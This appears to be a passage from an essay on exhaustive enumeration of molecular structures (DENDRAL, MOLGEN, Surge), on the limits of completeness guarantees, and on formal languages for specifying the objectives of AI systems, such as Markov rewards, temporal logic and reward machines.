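OMG is slow, partly because it calculates so many canonical forms. It took more than two days to generate the 4,106,823 isomers of C₇H₁₄O₇, which MOLGEN generated in 39 seconds. Yirik, Sorokina and Steinbeck (2021) returned to orderly generation in *MAYGEN* and narrowed the gap. For the 452,458 isomers of C₁₀H₁₆O, MOLGEN took 3 seconds, MAYGEN 10, and a parallel version of OMG 45.

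### Surge

McKay, Yirik and Steinbeck (2022), in *Surge*, overtook MOLGEN with an open-source program that divides the work into three stages. Furan, C₄H₄O, has a ring of four carbons and an oxygen, and shows how the stages work:

1. Surge generates the possible skeletons, without elements or double bonds. One of them is a ring of five points, which has ten symmetries.
2. It assigns the elements. All five positions for the oxygen are equivalent, so it keeps one. Two symmetries remain: leaving the ring alone and reflecting it through the oxygen.
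3. It distributes the extra bonds. The formula requires two, and they can go only between carbons. There are six ways to place them, and the reflection reduces these to four distinct structures.

One of the four is furan. The others have a triple bond or two adjacent double bonds in the small ring, which would put it under great strain.

Most of the work comes late, when few symmetries remain to check. For lysopine, C₉H₁₈N₂O₄, Surge generated 534,493 skeletons in 1.3 seconds. It then assigned elements to them in about 3 billion ways in 90 seconds, and from those it produced 5,979,199,394 molecules in another 100 seconds.

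On 30 formulas of natural products, Surge generated between 7 and 22 million molecules per second and never used more than 5 megabytes of memory. It was roughly 40 to 160 times as fast as MOLGEN 5.0, although McKay and colleagues extrapolated most of MOLGEN's times because it stops at about 2.1 billion structures. Surge's longest run took 63 hours and generated just over two trillion isomers. These times don't include writing the structures out, which takes several times longer than generating them, even in the fastest output format.

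This speed extends exhaustive listing to only slightly larger molecules, as sugars show. Peironcely and colleagues report 18,092 isomers for C₅H₁₀O₅, 267,258 for C₆H₁₂O₆ and 4,106,823 for C₇H₁₄O₇, so each added CH₂O multiplies the list by about 15. If that factor stayed the same, C₁₂H₂₄O₁₂ would have about three trillion isomers, and a program generating ten million per second would take three and a half days to list them. C₁₅H₃₀O₁₅ would take 33 years. Another hundredfold speedup would cut this to four months, but C₁₇H₃₄O₁₇ would still take 75 years.

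### Searching databases

For larger molecules, chemists had to give up the complete list. They usually start by comparing the measured spectrum with a library of spectra. *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* (Scheubert, Hufsky and Böcker, 2013) describes the standard ways to score a match. The simplest counts the peaks that two spectra share. The dot product, which is slightly more complex, multiplies the heights of matching peaks and adds up the results.

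In 2013 the two main commercial libraries held standard spectra of more than 200,000 and almost 600,000 compounds. Kerber and colleagues generated 3,699,858,517 possible structures for small molecules, of which 103,036 were known compounds and 9,136 had a spectrum in the library they checked. These figures overstate how much the library lacks, because many of the possible structures could never exist as stable compounds.

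A high score doesn't prove that a match is correct either, because related compounds often have similar spectra. Scheubert and colleagues add that, unlike protein researchers, chemists working with small molecules had no reliable way to estimate how many of their matches were false. A search can also miss a compound that is in the library, for example because the sample is impure.

The same review quotes a verdict that DENDRAL "failed in its major objective", the automatic identification of structures from mass spectra. This is a harsh judgment of the generator, which did what its designers intended, but a fairer one of the whole project, because the tester often left candidates tied.

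### Searching at random

Stochastic generators can propose structures that no database contains. They start with one structure, change it at random and use the measured data to guide the search. Christoph Steinbeck's program SENECA is an example. Yirik and Steinbeck explain that it replaced LUCY, an exhaustive program that took too long for molecules with more than 30 non-hydrogen atoms.

Jean-Loup Faulon devised a way to change a molecule's structure while preserving its formula and every atom's valence. The program picks four atoms and moves bonds among them so that each atom gains as many bonds as it loses. For instance, it can turn ethanol into dimethyl ether by removing the C–C bond and the O–H bond, then connecting the CH₃ carbon to the oxygen and the freed hydrogen to the other carbon.

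Faulon's program uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep a change to a structure. An error e measures how badly the structure fits the target, such as a measured spectrum. The program always accepts a change that lowers e. If e rises by Δe, it accepts the change with probability exp(−Δe/kT), where kT is a number that usually falls during the run. When Δe is 1, the probability is 37% at kT = 1 but less than 1% at kT = 0.2. The program can therefore leave a structure that is better than its neighbours but still wrong early in the run, and it rarely accepts a worse structure later.

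Genetic algorithms work with a population of structures. Jens Meiler's version, as Meringer describes it, scores the structures by comparing their predicted carbon NMR signals with the measured ones. Structures that fit better are more likely to become parents. A child keeps the bonds that its two parents share and takes each of the others from one parent at random. Some children also undergo a random change.

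Stochastic generators need a fast and accurate way to predict the data. Kerber and colleagues report that these generators worked well with NMR because NMR spectra can be predicted that way. In 2006 they knew of no attempt to build one for mass spectra, which are much harder to predict.

Neural networks can also propose structures, an approach Yirik and Steinbeck listed in 2021 as a new direction for the field. Their example is the generative autoencoder. During training, one part of the network compresses each known molecule into a short list of numbers, and another part reconstructs the molecule from them. Feeding new numbers into the second part produces new molecules. A network can also take a measured spectrum as input. In either case, its proposals depend on its training data, which omit most possible structures.

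### What a sampler cannot certify

Faulon tested his bond changes by computer and found that they could reach every isomer of a formula. But a search using these changes will usually visit only a small fraction of the isomers. If it returns a structure that fits the data well, the chemist has a good candidate but doesn't know whether an unvisited structure fits just as well.

Sampling all structures with equal probability gives more information but is harder than it sounds. Tossing a coin for each possible line between three numbered points produces a graph with two lines three times as often as a triangle, because the two-line graph can be numbered in three ways and the triangle in only one. John Dixon and Herbert Wilf found a method that corrects for such differences, and Leslie Goldberg and Mark Jerrum extended it to molecules with a given formula.

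Suppose a chemist draws 1,000 isomers of C₈H₆N₂O in this way and none fits the spectrum. If 0.3% of the isomers fitted, the chance of missing them all would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chemist can therefore be fairly confident that less than 0.3% of the isomers fit. But there are 109 million isomers, so more than 300,000 could still fit.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. For a list of N structures, it takes about 3N draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one, or 328 million draws here. Seeing every structure at least once would take about two billion draws on average. A program that lists the isomers in order has to produce only 109 million.

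Even these estimates fail for a neural network. If the network proposes the right structure with probability q on each draw, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Nobody can calculate this without knowing q, which may be tiny if the molecule is unlike those in the training data. The same applies to a language model that proposes hypotheses about an AI system's goals.

### Partial guarantees

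Sometimes mathematicians can count the structures without listing them, as with the amines. The method also works for a fixed skeleton. The dioxin skeleton has eight places for chlorine or hydrogen and four symmetries. There are 70 ways to place four chlorines. One symmetry leaves every place where it is, so it preserves all 70. Each of the other three swaps the places in four pairs, so it preserves only the six choices made up of two whole pairs. The number of distinct molecules is the average of these four counts, (70 + 3 × 6)/4 = 22.

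A count of this kind can show whether a list is complete, however the list was made. There are 22 molecules of this type, so a sampler has found them all once it has produced 22 different ones, and if it has produced 21, exactly one is missing. But mathematicians have counting formulas only for certain classes of molecules. When Meringer wrote his survey in 2009, the only way to count the isomers of an arbitrary molecular formula was to run a generator.

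Another option is to list every member of a smaller class. MOLGEN found 277,810,163 isomers for the formula of the amino acid phenylalanine. When Peironcely and colleagues required a benzene ring, OMG found 107,155, and with two large fragments it found 26. For cholic acid, C₂₄H₄₀O₅, MOLGEN stopped at its limit of about 2.1 billion structures, but OMG produced a complete list of 334 when given a fragment that covered most of the molecule.

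These lists are complete only for molecules that contain the fragments. Less visible settings can also exclude the right molecule. MOLGEN gives phosphorus three bonds by default, and with that setting it lists 51,323 structures for the formula of phosphoenolpyruvic acid. The acid isn't among them, because its phosphorus atom has five bonds.

In MOLGEN-MS, statistical classifiers choose the smaller class from the mass spectrum. They sometimes make mistakes, which can exclude the right structure.

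Chemists can measure how often a step of this kind loses the right answer, as Kerber and colleagues did for a cut-off in the ranking. They scored the correct structures for 1,000 library spectra and found that 90% scored at least 0.149, so keeping every candidate with at least that score should retain the right one about nine times in ten. For methyl pentanoate, this leaves 676 of 1,313 isomers. A much stricter cut-off, which only 30% of correct structures would pass, leaves 12 isomers and excludes methyl pentanoate itself. The 90% cut-off kept the right structure for 87 of the 100 spectra in their ranking test, but it also kept about 60% of the candidates on average.

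## What the completeness guarantee covers and how it fails

DENDRAL's generator is guaranteed to include the right structure if the formula, the valences and the constraints are all correct. This guarantee does not give a probability, whereas a cut-off that keeps the right structure nine times in ten leaves a chemist with a known risk of losing it.

### The exact statement

Let F be the formula, V the table of valences and C the chemist's constraints. G(F, V) is the set of all connected graphs that use exactly the atoms in F and give each atom the number of bonds listed for it in V, with a double bond counting as two and a triple bond as three. No atom bonds to itself, and drawings that differ only in how the atoms are numbered count as one graph. L is the set of graphs in G(F, V) that satisfy every constraint in C. A correct program that runs to the end is guaranteed to list every member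 of L exactly once and nothing else.

The completeness guarantee is about graphs and doesn't depend on any sample. To apply it to a sample, the chemist must also assume that the molecule's graph belongs to G(F, V) and satisfies every constraint in C. If both assumptions hold, the right structure is on the list. If the right structure is missing, the formula, a valence or a constraint must be wrong, unless the program is faulty or stopped early.

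Lindsay and colleagues write that a constrained generator is no longer necessarily complete, but that "those hypotheses not generated are precisely characterized". A constrained list leaves out some isomers of the formula, but each of them violates at least one constraint that the chemist entered. For example, CONGEN listed 47 candidates for the unknown C₁₂H₁₄O with four-membered rings banned. If a colleague proposes a structure with such a ring, the chemist knows without searching the list that the ban excluded it. If the ban looks doubtful, the chemist can remove it and run the program again. Someone who had written down 47 structures from memory couldn't explain in this way why the others were missing.

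The constraints show what the chemist ruled out, but not how good the evidence was. Lindsay and colleagues warn that users are tempted to trust the heuristics too much and forget how many assumptions a solution depends on.

### What molecular graphs leave out

Several compounds can share one graph. In 2-butene, CH₃–CH=CH–CH₃, the double bond cannot twist, so the two CH₃ groups stay either on the same side of it or on opposite sides, which gives two compounds with the same connections. A carbon atom with four different groups attached also has two possible arrangements, which are mirror images. Estradiol has five such carbons, so its graph stands for 2⁵ = 32 spatial forms, and the natural hormone is only one of them. By 1980 the team could generate all the stereoisomers (spatial variants) of a given graph, so a chemist could list them in a second step.

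Lindsay and colleagues list polymers among the things DENDRAL contained no information about. A sample of polyethylene contains chains of many lengths, so the chemist has no single formula to start from.

Some real molecules, such as diborane (B₂H₆), have no graph under the usual valences. Boron has a valence of three and hydrogen of one, so the valences add up to twelve, enough for six bonds, but connecting eight atoms takes at least seven. G(F, V) is therefore empty, and a correct generator would find no structure for a gas that chemists can make and store. In the real molecule, two of the hydrogens each bond to both borons, which is impossible if hydrogen has a valence of one.

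An empty list at least shows the chemist that something is wrong. MOLGEN's default valence for phosphorus was more misleading, because the program returned a long list of structures that omitted phosphoenolpyruvic acid.

Sometimes two graphs represent a single compound. In 1,2-dimethylbenzene, two neighbouring carbons of a benzene ring carry methyl groups. If the ring is drawn with alternating single and double bonds, the bond between those two carbons can be either single or double, which gives two different graphs. Chemists count only one compound, because the ring shares the electrons of its double bonds evenly. DENDRAL needed a separate "aromatic" bond type for such rings. The program never lists the same graph twice, but it can list the same compound twice if its notation distinguishes structures that chemists consider the same molecule.

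### How the right structure gets lost

Suppose a sample is methylhydrazine, CH₃–NH–NH₂, but the chemist enters the formula C₂H₆O. Both have a mass of 46, so a low-resolution instrument cannot distinguish them. The program lists ethanol and dimethyl ether, which is a complete list for the formula but does not include the sample's actual structure.

An impure sample causes a subtler failure, because the guarantee concerns a single molecule. Take a mixture of 1,2-propanediol, which has two OH groups, and dimethoxymethane, CH₃–O–CH₂–O–CH₃, which has none. Both have the formula C₃H₈O₂, so even an exact mass gives no hint that the sample contains two compounds. The chemist finds evidence of an OH group and of an oxygen between two carbons, and requires both in every candidate. Three structures qualify:

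- CH₃–O–CH₂–CH₂–OH
- CH₃–O–CH(OH)–CH₃
- CH₃–CH₂–O–CH₂–OH

None of them is in the sample. Each observation was correct, but the chemist had combined facts about two molecules into a description of one.

The more constraints a chemist adds, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If each of twelve constraints has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all twelve are true is 0.95¹², or about 54%. At 99% each, it is about 89%. Real constraints are neither independent nor equally reliable, but each one still shortens the list and makes it less certain that the right structure is on it.

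If the program finds no structure, something in the input must be wrong, because the molecule exists. This is the only clear sign of trouble it gives. Wrong input can also produce a list of structures, as the five estrogens with a single wrong answer showed. The chemist can look for a false constraint by dropping each of the twelve in turn, which takes twelve extra runs, and checking whether a better candidate appears. If two constraints are false, the chemist has to drop them together, and there are 66 pairs to try, each of which may produce a much longer list.

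### Alternatives that chemists had overlooked

Even with these limits, the generator found structures that experts had missed. In the mid-1970s the team worked with L. Minale's laboratory in Naples on lipids from a bacterium that thrives at very high temperatures. CONGEN produced five final candidates, including several the chemists had not considered. The chemists then began chemical work to tell the five apart. Jerrold Karliner's group at the company Ciba-Geigy ran CONGEN after proposing a structure from the spectra, to check whether they had overlooked any other plausible one.

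Cases like these show that chemists overlook structures, but not how often. The developers reported CONGEN's successes, and nobody seems to have counted the times it confirmed that a chemist's own list was complete.

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they held and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that the parts of a parent's body send out particles that form the offspring. On Stanford's reading, he never seriously considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that present theories probably have unconceived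 alternatives too.

A generator removes this worry for hypotheses that people could have written in the agreed notation but didn't, such as the structures that Minale's group missed, which were ordinary molecular graphs. It doesn't help with hypotheses that the notation cannot express. A chemist in 1900 with an exhaustive generator would still not have found the structure of diborane, because the missing idea was a hydrogen with two bonds. Many of Stanford's historical examples are closer to diborane than to the Naples lipids, because the later theory introduced new concepts.

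Lindsay and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They say a logic of discovery requires choosing a language for hypotheses and then choosing a sentence in that language that explains the data. DENDRAL addressed only the choice of sentence. Contrary to the common view, they thought a method for inventing new terms might exist, but they had not learned how to build one.

### Induction by enumeration

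In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon and Robert Hooke advocated finding the truth by eliminating every rival hypothesis, an approach that DENDRAL later revived. Lindsay and colleagues, following the historian Larry Laudan, say this approach lost support after objections from Newton, Condillac and LeSage. In the twentieth century Karl Popper treated the origin of hypotheses as a question for psychology, outside the logic of science.

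Lindsay and colleagues reply that systematic elimination makes sense if investigators can define the space of relevant hypotheses and have criteria for accepting or rejecting each one.

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold worked out what enumeration can achieve when the list of hypotheses is infinite. His learner sees an endless stream of examples and can revise its guess after each one. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. One method is to put all the hypotheses in a fixed order and always guess the first that fits every example so far. This works if the correct hypothesis is on the list and the examples eventually contradict every wrong hypothesis ahead of it.

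The second requirement can fail even with a complete list. Suppose the learner sees numbers from an unknown set, in any order and with repeats, and every number in the set eventually appears. The hypotheses are "the numbers up to 1", "the numbers up to 2", and so on without end, plus "all the whole numbers from 1 upwards". If "all" comes first, no example can contradict it, so if the set stops at 5, the learner never finds out. If "all" is further down, the learner still can't identify the finite sets that come after it. If "all" comes after every finite set, the learner never reaches it.

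Gold proved that no other method succeeds in cases like this either. The difficulty disappears if the learner is also told which numbers are outside the set, because the data then eventually contradict every wrong hypothesis.

DENDRAL avoided the infinite case because a molecular formula allows only finitely many graphs. The program could check every candidate and report all those that fit the evidence, instead of stopping at the first. It could rule out a wrong candidate only if the evidence contradicted it.

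Enumeration also depends on what a computer can calculate. Kevin Kelly argued in *The Logic of Discovery* (1987) that philosophers need the theory of computation to settle whether a logic of discovery is possible. Enumeration requires a program that can list the hypotheses and another that can check each one against the data. Checking can be impossible in principle. If the hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs, one of them may run forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can determine in advance which ones will. Molecules don't cause this problem, because a program can always finish checking whether a finite graph contains a given group of atoms.

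### Meta-DENDRAL

Meta-DENDRAL, the companion system that learned fragmentation rules from known molecules, shows how the same three stages work without a complete generator.

Lindsay and colleagues demonstrate the planner, INTSUM, on 13 spectra: ten monoketoandrostanes, two stereoisomers of these, and androstane itself, the bare skeleton. The chemist first uses a half-order theory to limit the kinds of break allowed. For the androstane skeleton, this left 37 processes, including the one in which the molecule stays whole. For each significant peak, INTSUM then searches the whole list for every process that could produce it.

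For androstan-3-one, which has its C=O group at position 3, explained peaks made up 46.3% of the total signal and unexplained peaks 32.5%. The program had set most of the rest aside as minor. Some peaks had more than one explanation. The peak at mass 259, for example, could come from the loss of either of two methyl groups. Lindsay and colleagues note that these alternatives often surprised chemists, who don't usually work through all the combinations.

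INTSUM's search is therefore exhaustive within the limits the chemist sets. The guarantee disappears in the next program, RULEGEN, which generalises from particular breaks to rules. It starts from a break in one molecule, such as

C–O–C(–C)–O\*C–C,

where the asterisk marks the bond that breaks. A template then determines which details to keep. It can preserve an atom's element, its number of neighbours other than hydrogen, and its number of double bonds. In one example, the template keeps the elements of the three atoms nearest the break and the number of neighbours of the leftmost one. The result is a rule for any carbon with three such neighbours that is attached to an oxygen: the bond on the far side of the oxygen breaks.

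The most general rule is the zero-order theory, which predicts many peaks that don't exist. The most specific rules each describe one break in one molecule. RULEGEN looks for useful rules in between by gradually adding detail to its templates. It can't try them all, because a template with six positions, each with three details to keep or drop, has 8⁶ = 262,144 versions, and this skeleton supplied up to 468 breaks to apply them to. The program searches coarsely, on the assumption that it can find approximate rules quickly and refine them later, so it never generates some rules.

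The tester, RULEMOD, removes rules that explain little or duplicate others, merges similar ones, and makes each rule more general or more specific depending on its right and wrong predictions.

Meta-DENDRAL produced usable rules. The team published its results on ketoandrostanes in 1976, and Tom Mitchell and G. M. Schwenzer later adapted the approach to carbon NMR. In ranking tests on ketoandrostanes, the steroid rules had mixed success at identifying molecules.

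Meta-DENDRAL was organised much like the original programs, and Lindsay and colleagues call the move to it a surprisingly small step. But its hypotheses were sets of rules instead of molecular graphs. An unknown molecule has one correct graph, while many sets of rules may fit the same spectra, and two sets that look quite different may make the same predictions. The team had no canonical form for rule sets and nothing comparable to a molecular formula to fix which rules were possible.

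Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) quote the AI researcher Allen Newell on this advantage of molecules in *DENDRAL*, their retrospective on the project. Newell credited the chemical valence model with providing "the clean space within which to search".

### Gray's criticism and the reply

Neil Gray, who had worked on DENDRAL, argued in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* (1987) that the project never achieved its original aim of giving chemists a tool for routine use, and that its theory-formation programs never derived new knowledge. He was disputing the writers on AI who, by the 1980s, often cited DENDRAL as proof that expert systems worked.

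To gauge how much CONGEN was used, he searched for publications that cited it as a tool and found about eight applications. He thought the program addressed a problem that seldom arose. A graduate student in a natural products laboratory might meet three or four new compounds a year, and working out their structures was the only enjoyable part of the job. Knowledge of how organisms build molecules usually narrowed the possibilities enough that nobody needed to consider hundreds of candidates. Chemists who analysed pollutants faced the problem more often, but they needed only a rough classification.

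Gray also objected to calling CONGEN and its companion programs AI. He said they had "essentially no AI content", so even wide use of them would not have been evidence about AI. He thought Meta-DENDRAL's rules were too weak to help identify molecules, because the program selected processes that occurred in most of the examples, and such processes rarely distinguish one compound from another. He did credit the project with advancing the mathematics of labelling graphs and changing how people thought about computers and problem solving.

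The journal *Chemometrics and Intelligent Laboratory Systems* asked Djerassi to review the paper. He passed it to his colleagues in a Stanford University memo (1987) and called its conclusions "quite devastating". Buchanan (1987) complained of "half-truths and innuendos" and of quotations without sources in *Neil Gray's conclusions*, an email to Feigenbaum and Lederberg. He admitted that Gray had sent him an early draft for comment and that he never returned it.

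Buchanan and Lederberg (1988) replied publicly in the same journal with *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs*, subtitled "Myth or Mythunderstanding?". Feigenbaum co-authored a manuscript version, *On Gray's Understanding of the Dendral Project and Programs* (Buchanan and Feigenbaum, 1988). In their 1993 retrospective, the founders still described DENDRAL as a tool that outside chemists had used in their own research, and still attributed its performance to its knowledge of chemistry.

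Both sides can be right about how much the program was used. Chemists could reach it over a network for years, so eight citations are strong evidence against widespread use. But companies often keep their results private, so their use of the program would often not show up in citations. In 1976 four outside groups used CONGEN regularly, and the team was turning others away because the shared computer was overloaded. A chemist at Eli Lilly wrote that his company used the program less than it would have liked because of possible security problems.

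Gray's point about AI is largely correct and explains why the guarantee was possible. The generator's completeness comes from a proof about graphs. DENDRAL's heuristics, such as the planner's rules about peaks, made the search manageable, but they could only remove structures from the list.

He also wrote that generating and ranking candidates does not prove a structure, and that chemists need X-ray crystallography or newer NMR methods that trace the molecule's skeleton. This is clearly true of ranking. Eliminating candidates, however, can prove a structure if only one candidate remains and the formula, the valences and every constraint are certain. Chemists seldom had that certainty, so they needed an independent check.

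### Five conditions for a complete list

DENDRAL's record suggests five conditions that any other kind of hypothesis would have to meet before a program could generate a complete and useful list.

1. The language of hypotheses must be able to express the truth. Chemists had about a century of evidence that graphs with fixed valences describe most organic molecules. That evidence came from outside the program, and no amount of generating could have replaced it.

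2. The set of hypotheses must be finite, as it is for a given formula, or a finite rule must describe it. Lederberg's method could also run through all ring-free molecules of every formula in dictionary order, although that list never ends. To finish, a program needs evidence that leaves only a finite part of the list, as an upper limit on the molecule's mass would.

3. Each hypothesis needs a canonical form, so that the program can recognise two descriptions of the same thing. Without one, Lindsay and colleagues point out, generation may never end. Investigators must also decide which differences matter, as chemists did when they chose to ignore or count stereoisomers.

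4. The program must be able to check each hypothesis against the evidence in a reasonable time. It helps greatly if the program can also reject an unfinished hypothesis, as CONGEN could.

5. The theory that connects hypotheses to data must not reject the truth. A theory of fragmentation that permits too many breaks leaves candidates tied, and another measurement may separate them. A theory that forbids a break that really occurs can remove the right molecule for good. Chemists could look for such mistakes by running their theory on compounds whose structures they already knew.

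## Defining a space of possible objectives

Chemistry provided DENDRAL with a language for describing hypotheses, a finite set of hypotheses, and a rule for deciding when two are the same. Anyone who wants to list the possible objectives of an AI system has to choose all three. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed many languages for objectives and worked out what each can express.

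### Markov decision processes

Most of these languages describe an agent in a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken in steps. The model has six parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a starting state
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each move from a state s to a next state s′
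- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The agent tries to maximize the expected total of its discounted rewards, and a policy that achieves this maximum is optimal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 after two steps. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

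The states, actions and transitions describe the environment, while the reward function and discount describe the objective. So in the simplest case, listing objectives means listing reward functions.

### A reward for every state

The simplest language for describing objectives is a table with one number for each state. Even three states allow infinitely many objectives. Suppose an agent values state A at 0, state C at 1 and state B at some x in between. If x is 0.5, the agent prefers B for certain to a gamble with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A, but if x is 0.3, it prefers the gamble. Each value of x gives a different objective, and no list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1.

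An investigator can make the list of objectives finite by allowing each state only a finite set of values. With k values and m states there are k^m possible tables assigning a value to each state, so ten values and twenty states give 10²⁰. Rounding leaves out almost every objective, but if the values are close enough together, each omitted objective has a neighbour on the list that disagrees with it only when the options are nearly equal in value. This isn't true in chemistry, where a molecule missing from the list has no near-copy that could replace it.

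### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Some objectives can't be expressed by any table, however fine. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent can take, and proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. In the simplest case, the robot can start in any cell. If all four policies are optimal, every direction is optimal in every cell, so a robot that zigzags does just as well. The reward can't rule out zigzagging because it depends only on the current move, not on whether that move matches the one before.

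A smaller example has two states, each with actions 1 and 2, and every policy visits both states. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that uses action 1 everywhere is also optimal, even though it fails the task.

In an environment with four states and three actions, the language can express only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of policies. There are 3⁴ = 81 policies that always take the same action in the same state, and they form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ different sets. Which policies are optimal depends only on which actions are optimal in each state. Each state has seven possible sets of optimal actions, so at most 7⁴ = 2,401 of the sets of policies can consist of exactly the optimal ones. Most of the others are arbitrary collections that nobody would call an objective, so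 the count overstates the practical problem. But Abel and colleagues sampled random sets, 200 at a time, in environments of about this size, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it in a single action. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An investigator who suspects a particular objective can therefore check whether the language includes it, but the algorithm can't help with an objective that nobody has thought of.

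*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies three broader classes that contain inexpressible tasks: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal. A multi-objective task has several goals that the agent must balance, and a risk-sensitive one depends on how widely the results vary as well as on their average. A modal task concerns what the agent could do; for example, it might require that the agent always be able to return to its starting point.

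Adding memory to the state removes some of these limits. If each state records the robot's previous direction as well as its position, a reward function can reward the robot for repeating that direction. But the investigator must know in advance which part of the history matters.

### Features and yes-or-no goals

Real environments have too many states for a table, so researchers often describe states by their features. In the warehouse, the features of a delivery might be whether the door is green, whether it is the nearest and whether the parcel is intact. The reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each feature f is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, n features give 3ⁿ objectives, or 59,049 for ten features.

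This list is short because a weighted sum can't express how features interact. Suppose the objective is to have exactly one of two lamps on. In any weighted sum, the rewards for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the rewards for "only the first" and "only the second", so the two states with one lamp on can't both have a higher reward than the other two.

A language that allows every interaction between features is much larger, even if it includes only yes-or-no goals. With n binary features there are 2ⁿ kinds of situation. A yes-or-no goal counts each kind as a success or a failure, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such goals.

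| Features | Kinds of situation | Yes-or-no goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Adding a feature squares the number of possible goals, whereas adding a carbon atom to a large amine multiplies the number of possible structures by only about 2.6. At ten million goals per second, roughly the speed of the molecule generator Surge, a program would take seven minutes to list the goals for five features and about 58,000 years to list those for six.

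Goals defined by n yes-or-no features have a simple canonical form. The program puts the 2ⁿ combinations of feature values in a fixed order and writes 1 for each that counts as success and 0 for each that counts as failure, so "green and nearest" and "nearest and green" produce the same string. For a given set of features, the list of goals is finite, complete and free of duplicates. But if the investigator includes the door's colour and forgets its distance, the list omits "reach the nearest door", and the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

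### Temporal logic

Yes-or-no goals over features describe a single moment, but goals written in linear temporal logic can describe a whole history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) builds formulas in this logic from basic statements about a step, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and the time words "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Two examples are "eventually at the green door" and "not dropped until delivered". Each formula is true or false of an entire history, and a policy's value is the probability that the policy produces a history that makes the formula true.

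A program can list every formula up to a given length. With two basic statements, there are 2 formulas with one symbol, 8 with two, 48 with three, 320 with four and 2,304 with five, for a total of 2,682. Many are duplicates. For example, "always always p" means the same as "always p". An algorithm can determine whether two formulas are equivalent, although this may take a very long time for longer formulas. The generator can therefore keep only the first formula with each meaning as the canonical form.

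The logic can't express degrees of success. Subramani and colleagues point out that it can't rank three policies as best, middle and worst when the policies and the environment are deterministic, because each policy then produces a single history, to which the formula assigns either 1 or 0.

It can also express objectives that discounted rewards cannot. Suppose an agent leaves a room with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, it never leaves. If ε is 0.001, it eventually leaves with probability 1, so the value of "eventually outside" jumps from 0 to 1. A single reward of 1 for leaving, discounted at 0.9, has an expected value of about 0.01 when ε is 0.001. Subramani and colleagues prove that discounted Markov rewards cannot produce such a jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes their value only slightly.

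### Reward machines

A reward machine adds a small memory to a reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate it with an agent that must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

1. The machine starts in state 0. If the agent reaches the coffee, the machine moves to state 1.
2. In state 1, reaching the office ends the task with a reward of 1.
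3. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

A reward that depended only on the agent's position couldn't express this task, because the office is in the same place whether or not the agent has the coffee. A reward machine can also express the task of the robot that must keep moving in one direction. It needs one state for the start and one for each direction.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward function. With more states, it can distinguish histories by any pattern that a regular expression can describe, meaning any pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetitions. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, it can't base rewards on how many times the agent has reached a state, because an unlimited count needs unlimited memory.

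The number of machines of a given size is finite if the rewards come from a finite set. In the coffee task, the machine reacts to four kinds of step: coffee, office, decoration or none of these. A two-state machine has eight entries to fill in, one for each combination of state and kind of step. Each entry needs a next state (0, 1 or the end) and a reward (0 or 1), which gives six options, so there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 such machines. With a third state, there are 12 entries with eight options each, which gives 8¹² = 68,719,476,736 machines.

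Many of these machines differ only in the names of their states, and others have states they never enter. A standard method from automata theory removes both kinds of duplicate. It deletes unreachable states, merges states that would give the same rewards from then on, and numbers the rest in the order the machine can first reach them. Two machines reduce to the same form exactly when they give the same rewards for every sequence of events.

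### Programs

A programming language can express richer objectives. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that computes a score from a record of the player's behaviour.

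Every program describes the gameplay in one part and gives the scoring rules in another. A program can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The programs contain 126 different structures. The five most common account for almost half of all occurrences, and 63 appear only once.

As with formulas, the number of programs up to a given length is finite, but there is no limit on length. Davidson and colleagues searched for programs rather than listing them all. They trained a scoring function to tell the participants' games from randomly damaged copies, then used an evolutionary search to find varied programs with high scores. Human raters found no significant difference between the participants' games and similar generated ones, but they rated generated games unlike any of the participants' as less human-like and less fun.

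This search works well for producing plausible games, but as a source of hypotheses about an AI system it has the weaknesses of any sampler. It also favours human-like goals, and a trained system's objective may not be human-like.

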